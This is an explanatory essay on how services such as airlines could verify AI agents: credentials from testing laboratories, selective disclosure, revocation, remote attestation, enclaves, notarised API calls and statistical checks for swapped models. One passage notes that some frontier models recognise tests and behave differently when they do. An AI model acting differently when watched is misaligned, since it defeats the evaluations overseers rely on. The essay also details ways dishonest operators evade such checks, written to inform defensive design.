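A service shouldn't ignore everything an operator says, because the incentive argument fails where the operator has nothing to gain from a false answer, such as when it lists the protocol features its agent supports. If the travel assistant's list wrongly includes the ability to pass the airline's questions to the user, the booking stalls and Example Travel loses the sale.

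Claims that put the operator at a disadvantage are even more believable. An agent that says it can't process video has to wait for a human to watch the recording, so its operator is unlikely to invent the limitation. But a stated limitation can be worthless as evidence when the operator benefits from it. For example, saying that an agent can't run code might get it past a restriction. Before believing a stated limitation, a service should check what the agent would gain from it under the service's own rules.

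Some claims are easy to test. Before opening an account for the assistant, the airline can call the number that Example Travel lists as its emergency contact. Other claims don't need testing because little depends on them. If an agent only wants to search public fares, or to buy a ticket that the airline can cancel without loss, an exaggerated success rate does the airline little harm.

As Prasetya acknowledges, a company that runs all the agents in its network can usually rely on their descriptions too, because no outsider wrote them. It still has to keep the descriptions up to date.

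A signed claim can be useful even to an airline that doesn't believe it. If Example Travel signs a statement that a user approves every payment, the airline can keep it and refuse to bear the loss when a traveller disputes a ticket that nobody approved.

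## Credentials issued by third parties

Example Travel could instead have an outside laboratory test its assistant and sign the results. An airline that has never dealt with Example Travel may still know the laboratory, which has less to gain from inflated results.

Such a statement is usually formatted as a *Verifiable Credential*, a signed set of claims that one party makes about another. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's technical standards, made version 2.0 a standard in May 2025 (Biometric Update, *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*). The laboratory is the *issuer*, the assistant is the *holder* and the airline is the *verifier*. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how this could work for AI agents.

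### From the test to the request

AgentDID gives each agent a *decentralised identifier* (DID). This is a string that anyone can look up to find the agent's public keys, without depending on a single company to run the look-up service. AgentDID uses a blockchain for this, which is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. For the travel assistant, the process would go as follows:

1. Example Travel registers a DID for the assistant with two pairs of keys. The company uses one pair to update the DID's entry, and the assistant uses the other for everyday signing. A thief who steals the everyday key therefore can't take over the identifier.
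2. The assistant sends the laboratory a signed list of claims, such as its model and its tools.
3. The laboratory checks the claims. It confirms that Example Travel controls the agent, sends a test query to each tool, and runs benchmarks suited to the agent's work.
4. The laboratory writes the results into a credential and signs it.
5. When the assistant contacts the airline, the airline sends it a new random number. The assistant replies with a signed message containing that number and the credential.
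6. The airline looks up the assistant's public key and checks the signature and the number. It then checks that it accepts this laboratory as an issuer, that the laboratory's signature is valid, that the credential is about this DID, and that it has not expired.

The random number makes a recorded reply useless to an eavesdropper. A stranger can copy the credential but can't sign with the assistant's private key. A signed Agent Card lacks this protection for visiting agents. However, Example Travel could give the same key to a different agent. Xu and colleagues also leave out a revocation check, which a careful airline would add.

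To check which model the agent runs, the laboratory sends it a fresh prompt and looks for a *watermark* in the answer. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's text and that anyone can detect with public information. The method works only for watermarked models. As with other spot checks, a dishonest operator could evade it by forwarding the prompt to the genuine model.

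### One credential, field by field

Xu and colleagues print an example credential for an agent that took AgentBench, a collection of tests for AI agents.

| Field | Value in the example | What the airline can check |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | The agent's DID | Whether the credential is about the agent that signed the message |
| `ratingSystem` and `ratingVersion` | AgentBench, v0.2.1 | Which test the score comes from, and what that test covers |
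| `ratingValue` and `bestRating` | 0.785 out of 1 | Whether the score meets the airline's minimum |
| `dimensionScores` | Planning 0.82, web shopping 0.75, operating system 0.68, lateral thinking 0.89 | Whether a good total hides a poor result on a relevant part |
| `reportUrl` | Link to the full report | How the issuer ran the test, if the report explains it |
| `datasetHash` | A shortened SHA-256 hash | Whether a given copy of the test data is the one that the issuer named |

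The dataset hash mainly helps someone who has the test data and wants to repeat the test. It does not prove that the issuer ran the test or scored it correctly. The hash in the example begins with the same characters as the hash of an empty file, so it is evidently a placeholder. The report link has no hash, although an airline is more likely to read the report than to rerun the test.

The printed credential also omits the issuer, dates, revocation status and signature, although the W3C format has a place for all of them. An airline could not complete step 6 without most of these. More seriously, the credential omits the test configuration, which is the model version, tools, number of attempts and budget.

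### What AgentDID's experiments measured

Xu and colleagues built a prototype and ran it on an Ethereum test network. Registering a DID took about 15 seconds and would have cost $0.88 at average prices on the main network. Credentials averaged 1.23 kilobytes.

One agent took about 13.5 seconds to fully check another, and this hardly changed when 50 pairs ran the check at once. Checking identity took about 6.5 seconds, mostly waiting for the blockchain. Most of the remaining time went on a small task that the verifier sets to test whether the agent is working. An airline could not add 13 seconds to every request, but it could run the check once at the start of a session.

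The prototype's issuer is a small program that fills in a stored template with the applicant's DID and signs it. The experiments therefore show that software can issue and check credentials efficiently, but they provide no evidence about whether the credentials' claims would be true. The paper's security proof doesn't address this either, because it assumes that issuers do their work correctly.

### Showing some claims and hiding others

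Example Travel may not want every website to read its whole credential, because details such as the assistant's servers and log-in methods could help an attacker. *Selective disclosure* lets a holder reveal some signed claims and withhold others without invalidating the issuer's signature. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) applies SD-JWT, a standard method for selective disclosure, to A2A Agent Cards. It is an internet draft, and the February version had an expiry date of 1 September 2026.

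Suppose the laboratory wants to let the holder hide the assistant's prompt injection result, 6 failures in 150 attempts. It combines the result with a random string, called a *salt*, and hashes the two together. It puts only the hash in the card it signs, and gives Example Travel the result and the salt separately. If the assistant later sends the airline the result and the salt along with the card, the airline can compute the hash and compare it with the one in the card. If the assistant sends only the card, the airline can't learn the result from the hash.

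The salt prevents guessing. There are only 151 possible results for 150 attempts, so without a salt the airline could hash each one until it found a match. Every field needs its own salt, but the draft's examples use the same one for all fields. If an issuer copied the examples, a service that received one field could use its salt to guess the others.

The draft also requires the assistant to prove that it controls the key named in the card. The assistant signs a short message that specifies the intended recipient, the time, and a hash of what it is presenting. The airline must reject the message if it is more than five minutes old or meant for someone else.

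Operators have a reason to hide their worst results. The issuer can prevent this because it decides which fields the holder may hide. In the draft, the issuer, the dates, the public key, and the agent's identifier, name, description and version are always visible. The holder can hide the agent's skills and the organisation that provides it, although an airline would want to know who provides the agent. A laboratory issuing credentials for access decisions would do better to make the operator and the test results always visible and let the holder hide the server details. If an operator refuses to reveal a field that the airline asks for, the airline can treat that field as blank.

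Software that follows the draft must support at least ES256, a common signature method, and should be ready to support others. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which is a new reason to prepare for a change. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but said they had not found weaknesses in the newer "post-quantum" standards from the US agency NIST.

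### Cancelling a credential

Suppose the laboratory discovers in July that its test bookings had leaked, so the assistant's score means little. Example Travel already has the credential, and its signature will remain valid, so the laboratory needs a way to tell airlines to stop accepting the credential.

*Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele) describes a way for a laboratory to revoke a credential it has issued. The laboratory publishes a long string of ones and zeros in which each credential has its own position. The credential contains the address of the list and its position, say 48,213. The digit at that position is one if the laboratory has revoked the credential and zero otherwise. To revoke a credential, the laboratory changes its digit to one and publishes the list again. A list for 100,000 credentials takes up 12.5 kilobytes, and far less after compression if nearly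 all the digits are zeros.

Sharing a list also protects privacy, which is one reason W3C recommends bundling many credentials. IETF's *Token Status List* (2024), a draft of a similar method, notes that an older kind of online check reveals to a third party which website someone is visiting. An airline that downloads the status of 100,000 agents does not reveal which of them just asked for a ticket.

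A revocation takes effect only when the airline next downloads the list, so an airline that keeps a copy for a day may accept a revoked credential for that long. Issuers can avoid much of this delay with credentials that expire quickly. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari et al., 2025) proposes credentials that last less than five minutes for NANDA, an index through which agents around the world could find and check one another. An issuer could then cancel a credential by not renewing it. But if the issuer's servers went down for a few minutes, every agent it certified would be left without a valid credential.

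### Why believe the issuer?

None of these checks shows that the laboratory tested the assistant well. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) leaves each verifier to evaluate the issuer and apply its own rules.

In AgentDID, the verifier keeps a list of issuers that it trusts. Ideally, the list would also specify which claims the verifier accepts from each issuer, since a company that is good at checking business registrations may know nothing about prompt injection. Xu and colleagues would leave legal compliance to suitably qualified issuers, and the same reasoning applies to capability tests.

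Few airlines could vet every laboratory themselves, so they would probably use shared registries. Raskar and colleagues propose *trust zones*, each covering, for example, a company, an industry or a region. Each zone decides what its credentials contain and how issuers grant and revoke them. Zones can also *cross-sign*, where one zone vouches for another's issuers. If an aviation zone cross-signed a hotel zone, an airline could accept a credential from a laboratory that only hotels had vetted.

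The airline would then also inherit the hotels' mistakes. A laboratory that is careful enough for room bookings, which guests can often cancel, may be too lenient for non-refundable tickets. An airline could handle this by accepting credentials from the other zone only for cheap or reversible actions. Registries also shift part of the problem to the organisations that run them, and give those organisations power over which agents can get in. Nandakumar and Jennings specify how to check a registry's signature but leave the registries out of scope.

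NANDA would let each client set further conditions, and Raskar and colleagues give "at least two independent audits" as an example. The system itself would not require these audits, and how strong a safeguard they provide would depend on who picks the auditors.

Suppose each laboratory wrongly passes 10% of bad agents. If the airline picks two laboratories that make unrelated errors, only 1% of bad agents will pass both. But if both use the same public benchmark, an agent that has memorised the answers will fool both, and the second audit adds almost nothing. The risk is even greater if the operator can choose the laboratories. If it submits a bad agent to ten laboratories that make unrelated errors, and shows the airline only the passes, it has about a 26% chance of getting at least two. Two audits that the operator chose can therefore be weaker evidence than one that the airline chose.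 Laboratories could prevent this selective reporting by registering every test before it starts and publishing the failures.

NANDA's sample record describes a Salesforce translation agent with a certification level of "verified" and lists Salesforce as the issuer. It also gives a performance score of 4.8 without stating the scale or naming the test. The record is only an illustration, but a program that accepted any record with a certification would accept it. An airline's software should at least check that the issuer and the operator are different organisations.

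### When the tested party pays

If Example Travel chooses and pays the laboratory, a laboratory that fails many agents may lose customers to a more lenient one. Bond issuers likewise choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

Still, a laboratory usually has more to lose from a false claim than an operator does. For example, a laboratory with 500 customers that each pay 2,000 euros a year would keep 2,000 euros a year by passing one customer's bad agent. It would lose a million euros a year if airlines found out and stopped accepting its credentials. The false pass would be profitable only if the chance of getting caught were below 0.2%.

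This protection is much weaker if one large customer provides half of the laboratory's income. Keeping that customer is worth 500,000 euros, so a false pass is profitable unless the chance of getting caught is above 50%. The protection also depends on false passes being realistically detectable. A single airline may notice that one agent books badly, but showing that the laboratory's passes are unreliable would take records from many agents, and probably several airlines.

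Changing who chooses and pays the laboratories would help more than asking them to be impartial. An airline association could assign each agent to a laboratory at random and pay a fixed fee from a fund that all operators contribute to. A second laboratory could repeat a sample of the tests. Airlines could also pay for the tests, since they rely on the results, although each would prefer to let the others pay.

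### Who could issue capability credentials today

Companies and standards groups are already developing credentials for agents, but mostly to establish identity and permission. DigiCert's *AI Agent Trust Overview* advertises a "passport" that records an agent's identity, connections and privileges. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes a framework that uses DIDs and Verifiable Credentials to show which agent is acting, for whom, and with what authority. In early demonstrations, agents used it to make purchases for consumers. The framework's three conformance levels concern identity, delegation and auditing, not how well the agent performs.

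*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that Indicio's ProvenAI, a commercial platform, issues credentials that agents can use to present proof of their capabilities as well as their authority. The paper doesn't describe any testing behind those capability claims.

In *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, Kech (2026) argues that the question is how to identify the organisations behind agents and hold them accountable, rather than what the agents can do. Kech was writing for GLEIF, a foundation that oversees a global system of company identifiers. The argument is fairly convincing for flight bookings, because the airline has little need to know the assistant's error rate if Example Travel has to pay for every wrong ticket. It is less convincing in the telemedicine case, because compensation does not undo a missed diagnosis, and it fails when the operator cannot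 pay.

Credentials for tested capability would have to come from organisations that run tests. Model developers already test their models, but they have a stake in the results. Independent laboratories and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also test models. Someone would still have to test the travel assistant with its own tools and instructions.

A December 2026 agreement with the White House could also lead to third-party credentials. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. By the same date, they are to announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. After the October incidents, services would like evidence about such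 controls.

It is unclear whether the AI labs' auditors will issue any credentials. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the labs' pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the commitments it lists requires an auditor to publish its findings, let alone sign them in a form that an airline's software could read. Each company also hires its own auditor, and might be that auditor's largest customer. If the auditors did sign statements about particular model versions, operators could attach them to their agents' records, but Example Travel would still need another issuer for its booking test.

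### Where an honest credential can mislead

Even if the laboratory is honest and competent, and airlines pay for its work, its score may not predict how well the assistant books flights. The total of 0.785 in AgentDID's example is the unweighted average of four scores, for planning in a simulated household, shopping on a simulated website, operating a computer and solving lateral-thinking puzzles. Only the shopping score has much to do with buying a ticket. An agent that scored 0.40 on shopping and about 0.91 on each of the other tests would have the same total.

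Even a good shopping score is weak evidence that an agent will handle fare conditions or passenger names correctly. A better test would use a copy of the airline's own booking pages, with no real payments. The airline could also compare agents' scores with their later booking errors. If agents that score 0.9 make wrong bookings as often as agents that score 0.6, the airline has no reason to keep asking for the score.

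Many frontier models can recognise a test, and some behave differently when they do. This affects tests run by independent laboratories as much as those run by developers. It matters less for tests of ability, where a success still shows that the model can do the task, than for tests of tendencies, such as whether the assistant works around a blocked page. A laboratory could make its tests more realistic by replaying past bookings with the names changed, and could report how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test.

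Certification is least reliable when the agent changes afterwards. Suppose the laboratory signs the credential on 2 June and Example Travel replaces M-3 with a cheaper model on 3 June. The signature stays valid, as it did on the company's own record from May. The laboratory does not know about the change, so it does not revoke the credential, and the airline's checks would all succeed.

AgentDID includes two live checks. In one, the verifier gives the agent a small task, such as summarising a text, fetching the date and computing a hash. In the other, the two sides compare hashes of their conversation so far. These checks would expose an agent that had crashed, lost access to a tool or forgotten the conversation, but a cheaper model could easily pass both.

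Otsuka and colleagues argue that a one-time check is inherently incomplete for AI agents, partly because the same input can produce different outputs. They describe a proposal to put a hash of the model's parameters and software version in the agent's DID record, so that changing the model would invalidate the identity. This would help only if someone trustworthy computed the hash from the model in use. Example Travel could not compute it if it used M-3 through the developer's API, because it would not have the parameters.

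A similar gap exists between an agent's card and its software. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes a system that verifies an agent's identity before trusting its card. The card has no cryptographic link to the automated process that built the agent, so a valid identity does not show where the card came from.

Frequent renewal doesn't solve the problem if the issuer only re-signs old results. A credential could be five minutes old and contain a test score from last year, so it should give the dates of both the test and the signature. The laboratory could also require operators to report changes, and run surprise retests to catch operators that don't. But if it retested each agent at random about once a month, an unreported change would go unnoticed for about a month on average. To catch the switch on 3 June, the airline would need attestation from the computer that runs the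 agent.

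## Attesting which system is running

*Remote attestation* could expose Example Travel's switch to a cheaper model the day after the laboratory signed its credential. In this method, a computer reports which software it has loaded and signs the report with a key that its operator should not be able to reach. The method suits an agent less well than a server that always runs the same program, because the agent's model may run on another company's computers and the text that steers the agent changes at every step.

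### From a measurement to a decision

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, IETF RFC 9334) defines the roles that most current proposals use. The *attester* is the computer that reports on itself, here the server that runs the assistant. The *RATS verifier* checks the report. The *relying party*, here the airline, receives the result and decides what to do. An airline that checks a credential is also called a "verifier", but in a different sense.

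The RATS verifier needs help from two other parties. An *endorser*, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the hardware. A *reference value provider* supplies the measurements that the approved software should produce. The laboratory could supply them for the assistant, since it knows which software it tested.

Suppose Example Travel runs M-3 on its own server. A check would go as follows:

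1. As the server starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before running it. A program in read-only memory measures the start-up program, which measures the operating system, which measures the agent's software and the model file. No layer can alter the record of its own measurement.
2. The RATS verifier sends the server a *nonce*, a fresh random number.
3. The server's hardware signs the measurements and the nonce. RATS calls the signed report *evidence*.
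4. The RATS verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares each measurement with its reference value.
5. The airline receives the result and applies its own rules.

With invented hashes, the reports before and after the switch might look like this:

| Measured item | Reference value | Report on 2 June | Report on 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | `a71f...` | `a71f...` | `a71f...` |
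| Agent software | `30bd...` | `30bd...` | `30bd...` |
| Model file | `7be2...` | `7be2...` | `c904...` |

The last row exposes the new model. It does not show which model replaced M-3, or whether the new one is worse.

The nonce prevents Example Travel from sending the 2 June report again on 3 June. *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) also recommends rejecting reports more than 300 seconds old. Under RATS, the agent can collect a result once and carry it to many services, like a passport, or the airline can send the evidence for checking each time, like a background check. The passport method is quicker but gives the operator time to change the software after the check.

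A fresh report can still come from the wrong machine. Example Travel could run the approved model on one server to answer attestation challenges and the cheaper model on another to handle requests. To prevent this, the attested software generates its own signing key, and the hardware includes the public half in the signed evidence. The agent signs its requests to the airline with the same key. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) requires this link between key and evidence for any claim that an answer came from attested hardware. The RATS verifier must also confirm that the measured software signs only requests that its own model produced. Otherwise the software could add a valid signature to a request written elsewhere.

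### Attestation tokens for agents

The IETF's Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a standard format for attestation claims. An EAT can be a JSON Web Token, the format that OpenID Connect uses for its ID tokens, and OIDC-A's `agent_attestation` field could carry an EAT. The EAT standard has no claims specific to AI models, but several drafts propose some.

*Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025) proposes a `model_fingerprint`, a map of `agent_capabilities`, and a place for a third party's endorsement. The example capabilities include planning methods, model names and tools such as web access. Hardware can hash a model file, but it cannot measure how well an agent plans. Without a credible endorsement, the capability map is still self-declared, even inside an attestation token. The draft has expired, according to its IETF page.

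*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) focuses on things that software can hash, such as the model's weights, its architecture and the policy for its inputs. A trusted layer beneath the agent, rather than the agent itself, reports the model's hash. If an agent uses several models, each has a nested entry, so an assistant that searches with a cheap model and makes payments with a stronger one could document both.

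The draft also has text fields for capabilities and data retention. A retention policy of "session" is only a promise unless someone has inspected the measured software and confirmed that it deletes passenger data after the session.

Tsyrulnikov's draft covers a single answer. One request to one model produces one signed receipt, which contains hashes of the model, the request and the response. The signature covers every field, but Tsyrulnikov warns that it proves only that the software made the claims, and sorts them by how someone else could confirm them:

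| Claim in the receipt | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | None, because the operator chooses the text |
| Time of the answer | None, because the software uses its own clock |
| Model hash | Comparison with a known-good hash |
| Request and response hashes | Recalculation from the original messages |
| Software measurements | Comparison with the platform's attestation document, after someone has validated it |

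An airline normally sees only the web request that the agent sends, not the prompt or the model's answer, so it could not recompute the request and response hashes unless the operator handed over those messages. An auditor investigating a disputed booking might be able to obtain the messages.

IETF (2026) also hosts an OAuth draft under which a log-in server would receive an attested identifier for the agent instance, along with its platform, model and runtime. The server would then include that identity in the access token, so the airline could avoid processing raw hardware evidence. None of these drafts has become a standard.

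### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer that runs software in memory the computer's owner cannot normally read or change. Its hardware signs the measurements. If the operator runs the model itself, an enclave can show that a particular program ran without interference. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VET Your Agent* that running a model this way takes about 1 to 1.3 times as long as running it normally.

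The evidence may not cover the whole computer. Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), but Tsyrulnikov's receipts cover only the enclave on the main processor. Showing that the GPU is protected requires separate evidence, and the draft forbids presenting a receipt as covering the GPU.

A careful RATS verifier also makes two checks that are easy to miss. It rejects evidence from an enclave in debug mode, which can be valid even though the enclave does not offer the usual protection. It also rejects a receipt that lacks the measurement of the agent's software, even if every measurement in the receipt matches. An operator could submit such a receipt on Intel's TDX system, where the measurements that identify the application can be in optional fields and the software that writes the receipt determines which fields to include.

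Attestation depends on the hardware keeping its signing keys secret. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated physical attacks on widely used enclaves. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, which let them observe or manipulate the data passing between the two and, in some cases, recover the keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key can sign a report claiming that an enclave ran software it never ran. Tsyrulnikov therefore explicitly assumes that the hardware is sound, and states that a compromise voids every guarantee about the enclave.

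It therefore matters who has physical access to the machine. An operator that rents an enclave in a large cloud company's data centre would probably need help from the company's staff to attack it. An operator that keeps the server in its own office already has physical access, and it has a motive if using a cheaper model would save enough money. An airline could reasonably accept evidence from the rented enclave and treat the same evidence from the office server as weaker. To do this, the airline would need evidence of where the server is, which a processor's signature alone may not provide.

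### A hash in the identity record

Putting the model's hash in the agent's identity record takes little work, since someone only has to hash the file once. But the hash isn't evidence of what is running, because anyone can copy it. For an openly downloadable model, the correct hash is public, so a dishonest operator could put it in the record and run something else. The recorded hash is still useful as a reference value that the airline can compare with a measurement of what is running.

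In Damodaran's protocol, someone first enrols a hash of the agent's configuration. The agent must later use a key in secure hardware to prove that its current configuration has the same hash. The protocol does not detect some later changes, and Damodaran lists replacing or fine-tuning the model's weights after enrolment among them.

### Workload identity with SPIFFE

Many companies already use *SPIFFE*, a system for identifying *workloads*, which are programs running on servers. Kasselman and colleagues recommend it for agents. A SPIFFE identifier has the form `spiffe://<trust-domain>/<path>`, so the assistant's might be `spiffe://example-travel/assistant`. The company's platform collects facts about the program, such as where it is running and which software it contains, and checks them against its own policy. It then issues a short-lived credential, which is either a certificate or a token.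 The platform runs these checks when it issues or renews the credential, so they need not slow down every request.

Otsuka and colleagues compared ten standards and guidelines and rated only one item, SPIFFE together with a related IETF framework, as production-ready. An IETF working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues.

SPIFFE would probably not help with the 3 June switch. Otsuka and colleagues write that it "authenticates the container and not the content". Kasselman and colleagues treat the agent as a workload that calls a separate language model, so the workload could keep its identifier while calling a different model. Example Travel would also normally run the platform that does the checking, so its SPIFFE credential protects the airline from a stranger posing as Example Travel's assistant but not from Example Travel itself.

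### VET and notarised calls

Grigor and colleagues designed VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) for the case in which the company running an agent is dishonest. They define an agent as a pair *A* = (*Core*, *T*), where *Core* is the language model and *T* is the set of tools it may use. The agent's identity record, its *Agent Identity Document* (AID), pairs a description of each component with a way to check that component's output:

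AID = ((*Core*, *V*<sub>Core</sub>), {(*t*, *V*<sub>t</sub>) for each tool *t* in *T*})

Here *V* is the information that someone needs to check the component's proofs, such as a public key. The agent's identifier is the hash of the whole document, so naming a different model or adding a tool produces a different identifier. An abridged version of their sample reads:

```
agent_name       VeriTradeBot
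core
  model          gpt-4o-2024-05-13
  endpoint       (OpenAI's API address)
  verification   TLSNotary, with the notary's public key
tool
  name           PriceFeedAPI
  endpoint       (CoinGecko's price address)
  verification   Consensus, with a committee of 7
agent_hash       sha256:27c8...
```

An output is authentic if it appears in a valid record of the agent's steps, either as text from the model or as an instruction to a tool. Grigor and colleagues prove that the check on the whole record is sound if the check on each component is sound, but only against attackers whom every component's check can resist. For example, an attacker who can defeat the check on a price feed can insert a false price into an otherwise genuine record.

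VET uses *notarised* calls for models that an operator reaches through a developer's API, and the developer does not have to change anything. Ordinary web encryption lets the operator read the model's reply but not prove to others that it is genuine. In a notarised call, the operator and an independent notary jointly run the encrypted connection to the API. Neither can complete it alone, and only the operator can read the messages. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript, and the operator can later reveal selected parts, such as the model's name and its answer, while keeping its API key and instructions hidden.

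A faster option is to send the call through a relay inside an enclave, which signs what passes through it. The relay handles the messages unencrypted, so the operator has to trust the enclave with its API key and prompts. Grigor and colleagues measured both methods with short, fixed-size messages:

| Model | Direct call | Enclave relay | 1st notarised message | 32nd notarised message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
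| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

The delay grows because each call to the model includes the whole conversation so far, and longer transcripts take longer to notarise. Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically less than threefold. That fits the average for a 32-message session with Claude Haiku 4.5, which took about 4.2 seconds per message, compared with 1.8 for a direct call. By the 32nd message, however, four of the five models took more than three times as long as a direct call. Summarising older messages would limit the growth. A few extra seconds would hardly matter when buying a ticket, but they would add up for an assistant that makes dozens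 of calls while comparing fares.

The method has several gaps. If the notary's signing key leaks, or the notary colludes with the operator, someone could forge proofs of conversations that never happened. The scheme does not guarantee freshness, so an operator could present an old proof as new. The operator can also run the agent ten times and show only the answer it likes, since all ten proofs are genuine. A bank or an airline could guard against old proofs by adding its own nonce to the task, but this would not stop the operator from choosing among several runs.

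### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. In principle, Example Travel could use one to prove to the airline that a particular answer came from running a model with a particular hash on a particular input, while keeping the model's weights secret. The airline would not have to trust a chip manufacturer or a notary.

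Computing power limits the use of cryptographic proofs. Grigor and colleagues estimate that these proofs multiply the computation required by roughly 100 to 10,000. They report about 15 seconds for a proof involving LeNet-5, an image-recognition network with only 61,000 parameters; large language models have billions. The researchers consider the method suitable for small models and tools inside an agent, such as a program that checks whether a price is within a limit.

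Damodaran reports much better figures from a prototype: about 187 milliseconds to generate a proof, less than 5 to check it, and less than 300 bytes to store it. But Damodaran's example is a proof that the hash of the agent's configuration matches an enrolled value, which takes far less computation than proving that a model computed an answer. A proof of matching hashes is fast and small enough to use for every booking, but it doesn't establish that the model with that hash wrote the request. The airline would still need hardware or a notary for that.

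### Testing the answers

The audits that found sellers substituting one model for another relied only on the models' answers, not on any of these mechanisms. In one common approach, a tester repeatedly asks the official service and the suspect one the same questions. A model's answers are partly random, so a single difference proves little. The tester therefore calculates how often two services running the same model would differ by as much as these two did.

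Checking a system against a reference profile requires no chip, notary or cooperation from the operator. It can also be cheap. Fang and colleagues paid $0.67 to check for GPT-6 Astra once they had its profile.

Test questions detect a swapped model only with some probability, which is low when the operator swaps few requests. If an operator sends a random share *q* of requests to a cheaper model, the chance that *n* test questions all reach the genuine model and miss the swap is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 20 questions, that chance is about 4% if the operator swaps 15% of requests, but 82% if it swaps 1%. Even when a question reaches the cheaper model, its answer may not reveal the swap.

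A pass also shows less than a matching hash. A lightly fine-tuned copy of M-3 might answer the test questions exactly as M-3 does and differ only on airline fares. The tests work better for Example Travel, which wants to know whether its supplier has replaced a large model with a small one, than for an airline that needs to know whether an agent is exactly the system the laboratory tested.

### Tying a test score to a model hash

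The credential that Xu and colleagues print includes a hash of the test data but no hash of the model, so with only that credential, the airline could not compare the certified system with the running one, however good the attestation. Some researchers have addressed this by attesting the test itself.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues built an early version in *Laminator* (2024). They used enclaves to produce signed "property cards", which record facts about a model, such as its accuracy, and link them to the model that was measured. They also produced signed inference cards, which link a single answer to its input and the model that produced it.

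Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues apply the idea to safety benchmarks in *Attestable Audits* (2025). A developer may not want to give an auditor its weights, and the auditor may not want to give the developer its questions, since the developer could train on them. Both can instead send their material to an enclave whose program they have inspected. The enclave runs the benchmark and signs the result, so a user can later verify that they are dealing with the audited model. A prototype ran typical audit benchmarks on the open-weight model Llama 3.1.

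For the travel assistant, the signed result might read "9 wrong fares in 200, model `7be2...`, agent software `30bd...`". When the assistant asks for a ticket, the airline compares those hashes with the ones in the assistant's attestation report. After the 3 June switch, the hashes would not match, so the airline would treat the new system as untested without waiting for the laboratory to revoke anything.

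The enclave confirms that the test ran as written, so a laboratory can no longer invent a score. The test may still be badly chosen, and the laboratory can still report results selectively unless the auditor logs every run. If the enclave tests only the bare model, the score, like a developer's system card, doesn't show how the model performs with its tools and instructions.

### An open-weight model on the user's own machine

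Suppose the traveller downloads an open-weight model and runs the assistant on a laptop. Anyone can get the reference value by downloading the same file and hashing it. But a trustworthy measurement is hard to get, because the traveller controls the laptop.

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, grades the protection that different machines can offer:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Software stores the agent's keys |
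| AL1 | A platform service stores the keys, without isolated hardware |
| AL2 | A security chip protects the keys, but the rest of the software is not isolated |
| AL3 | An enclave protects the keys and the agent's code, and measures the software that runs the agent |

A laptop typically reaches AL2. The airline can then learn that requests are signed with a key that nobody can copy off the laptop, which would help it block a misbehaving agent, but it does not learn which model wrote the requests. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a common type of security chip relies on other software to collect and supply measurements. A traveller with full control of that software could supply the published hash while running a modified model. Ganesan's threat model excludes attackers with administrator rights, but the owner of a personal laptop usually has them.

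The traveller could reach AL3 by moving the model to a cloud enclave, but would then have to rent a server and could no longer keep everything at home. Ganesan's design uses the same protocol in both places and issues a new key when the agent moves. It has not yet been fully implemented.

### A closed model behind an API

In the more common commercial case, Example Travel sends each prompt to M-3's developer and receives an answer. Example Travel has no weights to hash, and an enclave on its server could measure the assistant's software but not the model. For models accessed this way, Messous and colleagues suggest including the model's identifier, which a RATS verifier can match to an endorsement from the developer.

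An endorsement shows that M-3 exists and that the developer vouches for it, but not that the assistant used M-3 for this booking. A notarised call comes closer, because it shows that a particular web address returned this answer to a request for M-3. However, if Example Travel buys access from a reseller, the transcript shows the reseller's address and does not establish which model the reseller used. To avoid this problem, an airline could accept only proofs that involve the developer's own address.

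Even then, the airline relies on the developer to run the model it names. Grigor and colleagues treat the API provider as trusted and exclude faulty or colluding providers from their threat model. If the developer updates a model without changing its name, the notarised transcript doesn't show the change. The airline can reduce this risk by requiring a dated version name, like the one in VET's sample record, but the developer still controls which model that name refers to.

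The developer could close most of the gap by running M-3 in an enclave and returning a receipt with each answer. The receipt would contain M-3's hash, and the laboratory's score could refer to the same hash. The weights would stay secret, but the developer would have to change its service, and the GPUs would need attestation that Tsyrulnikov's first version leaves out. A travel company probably has too little influence to get the developer to do this on its own, but a group of banks or airlines might have enough.

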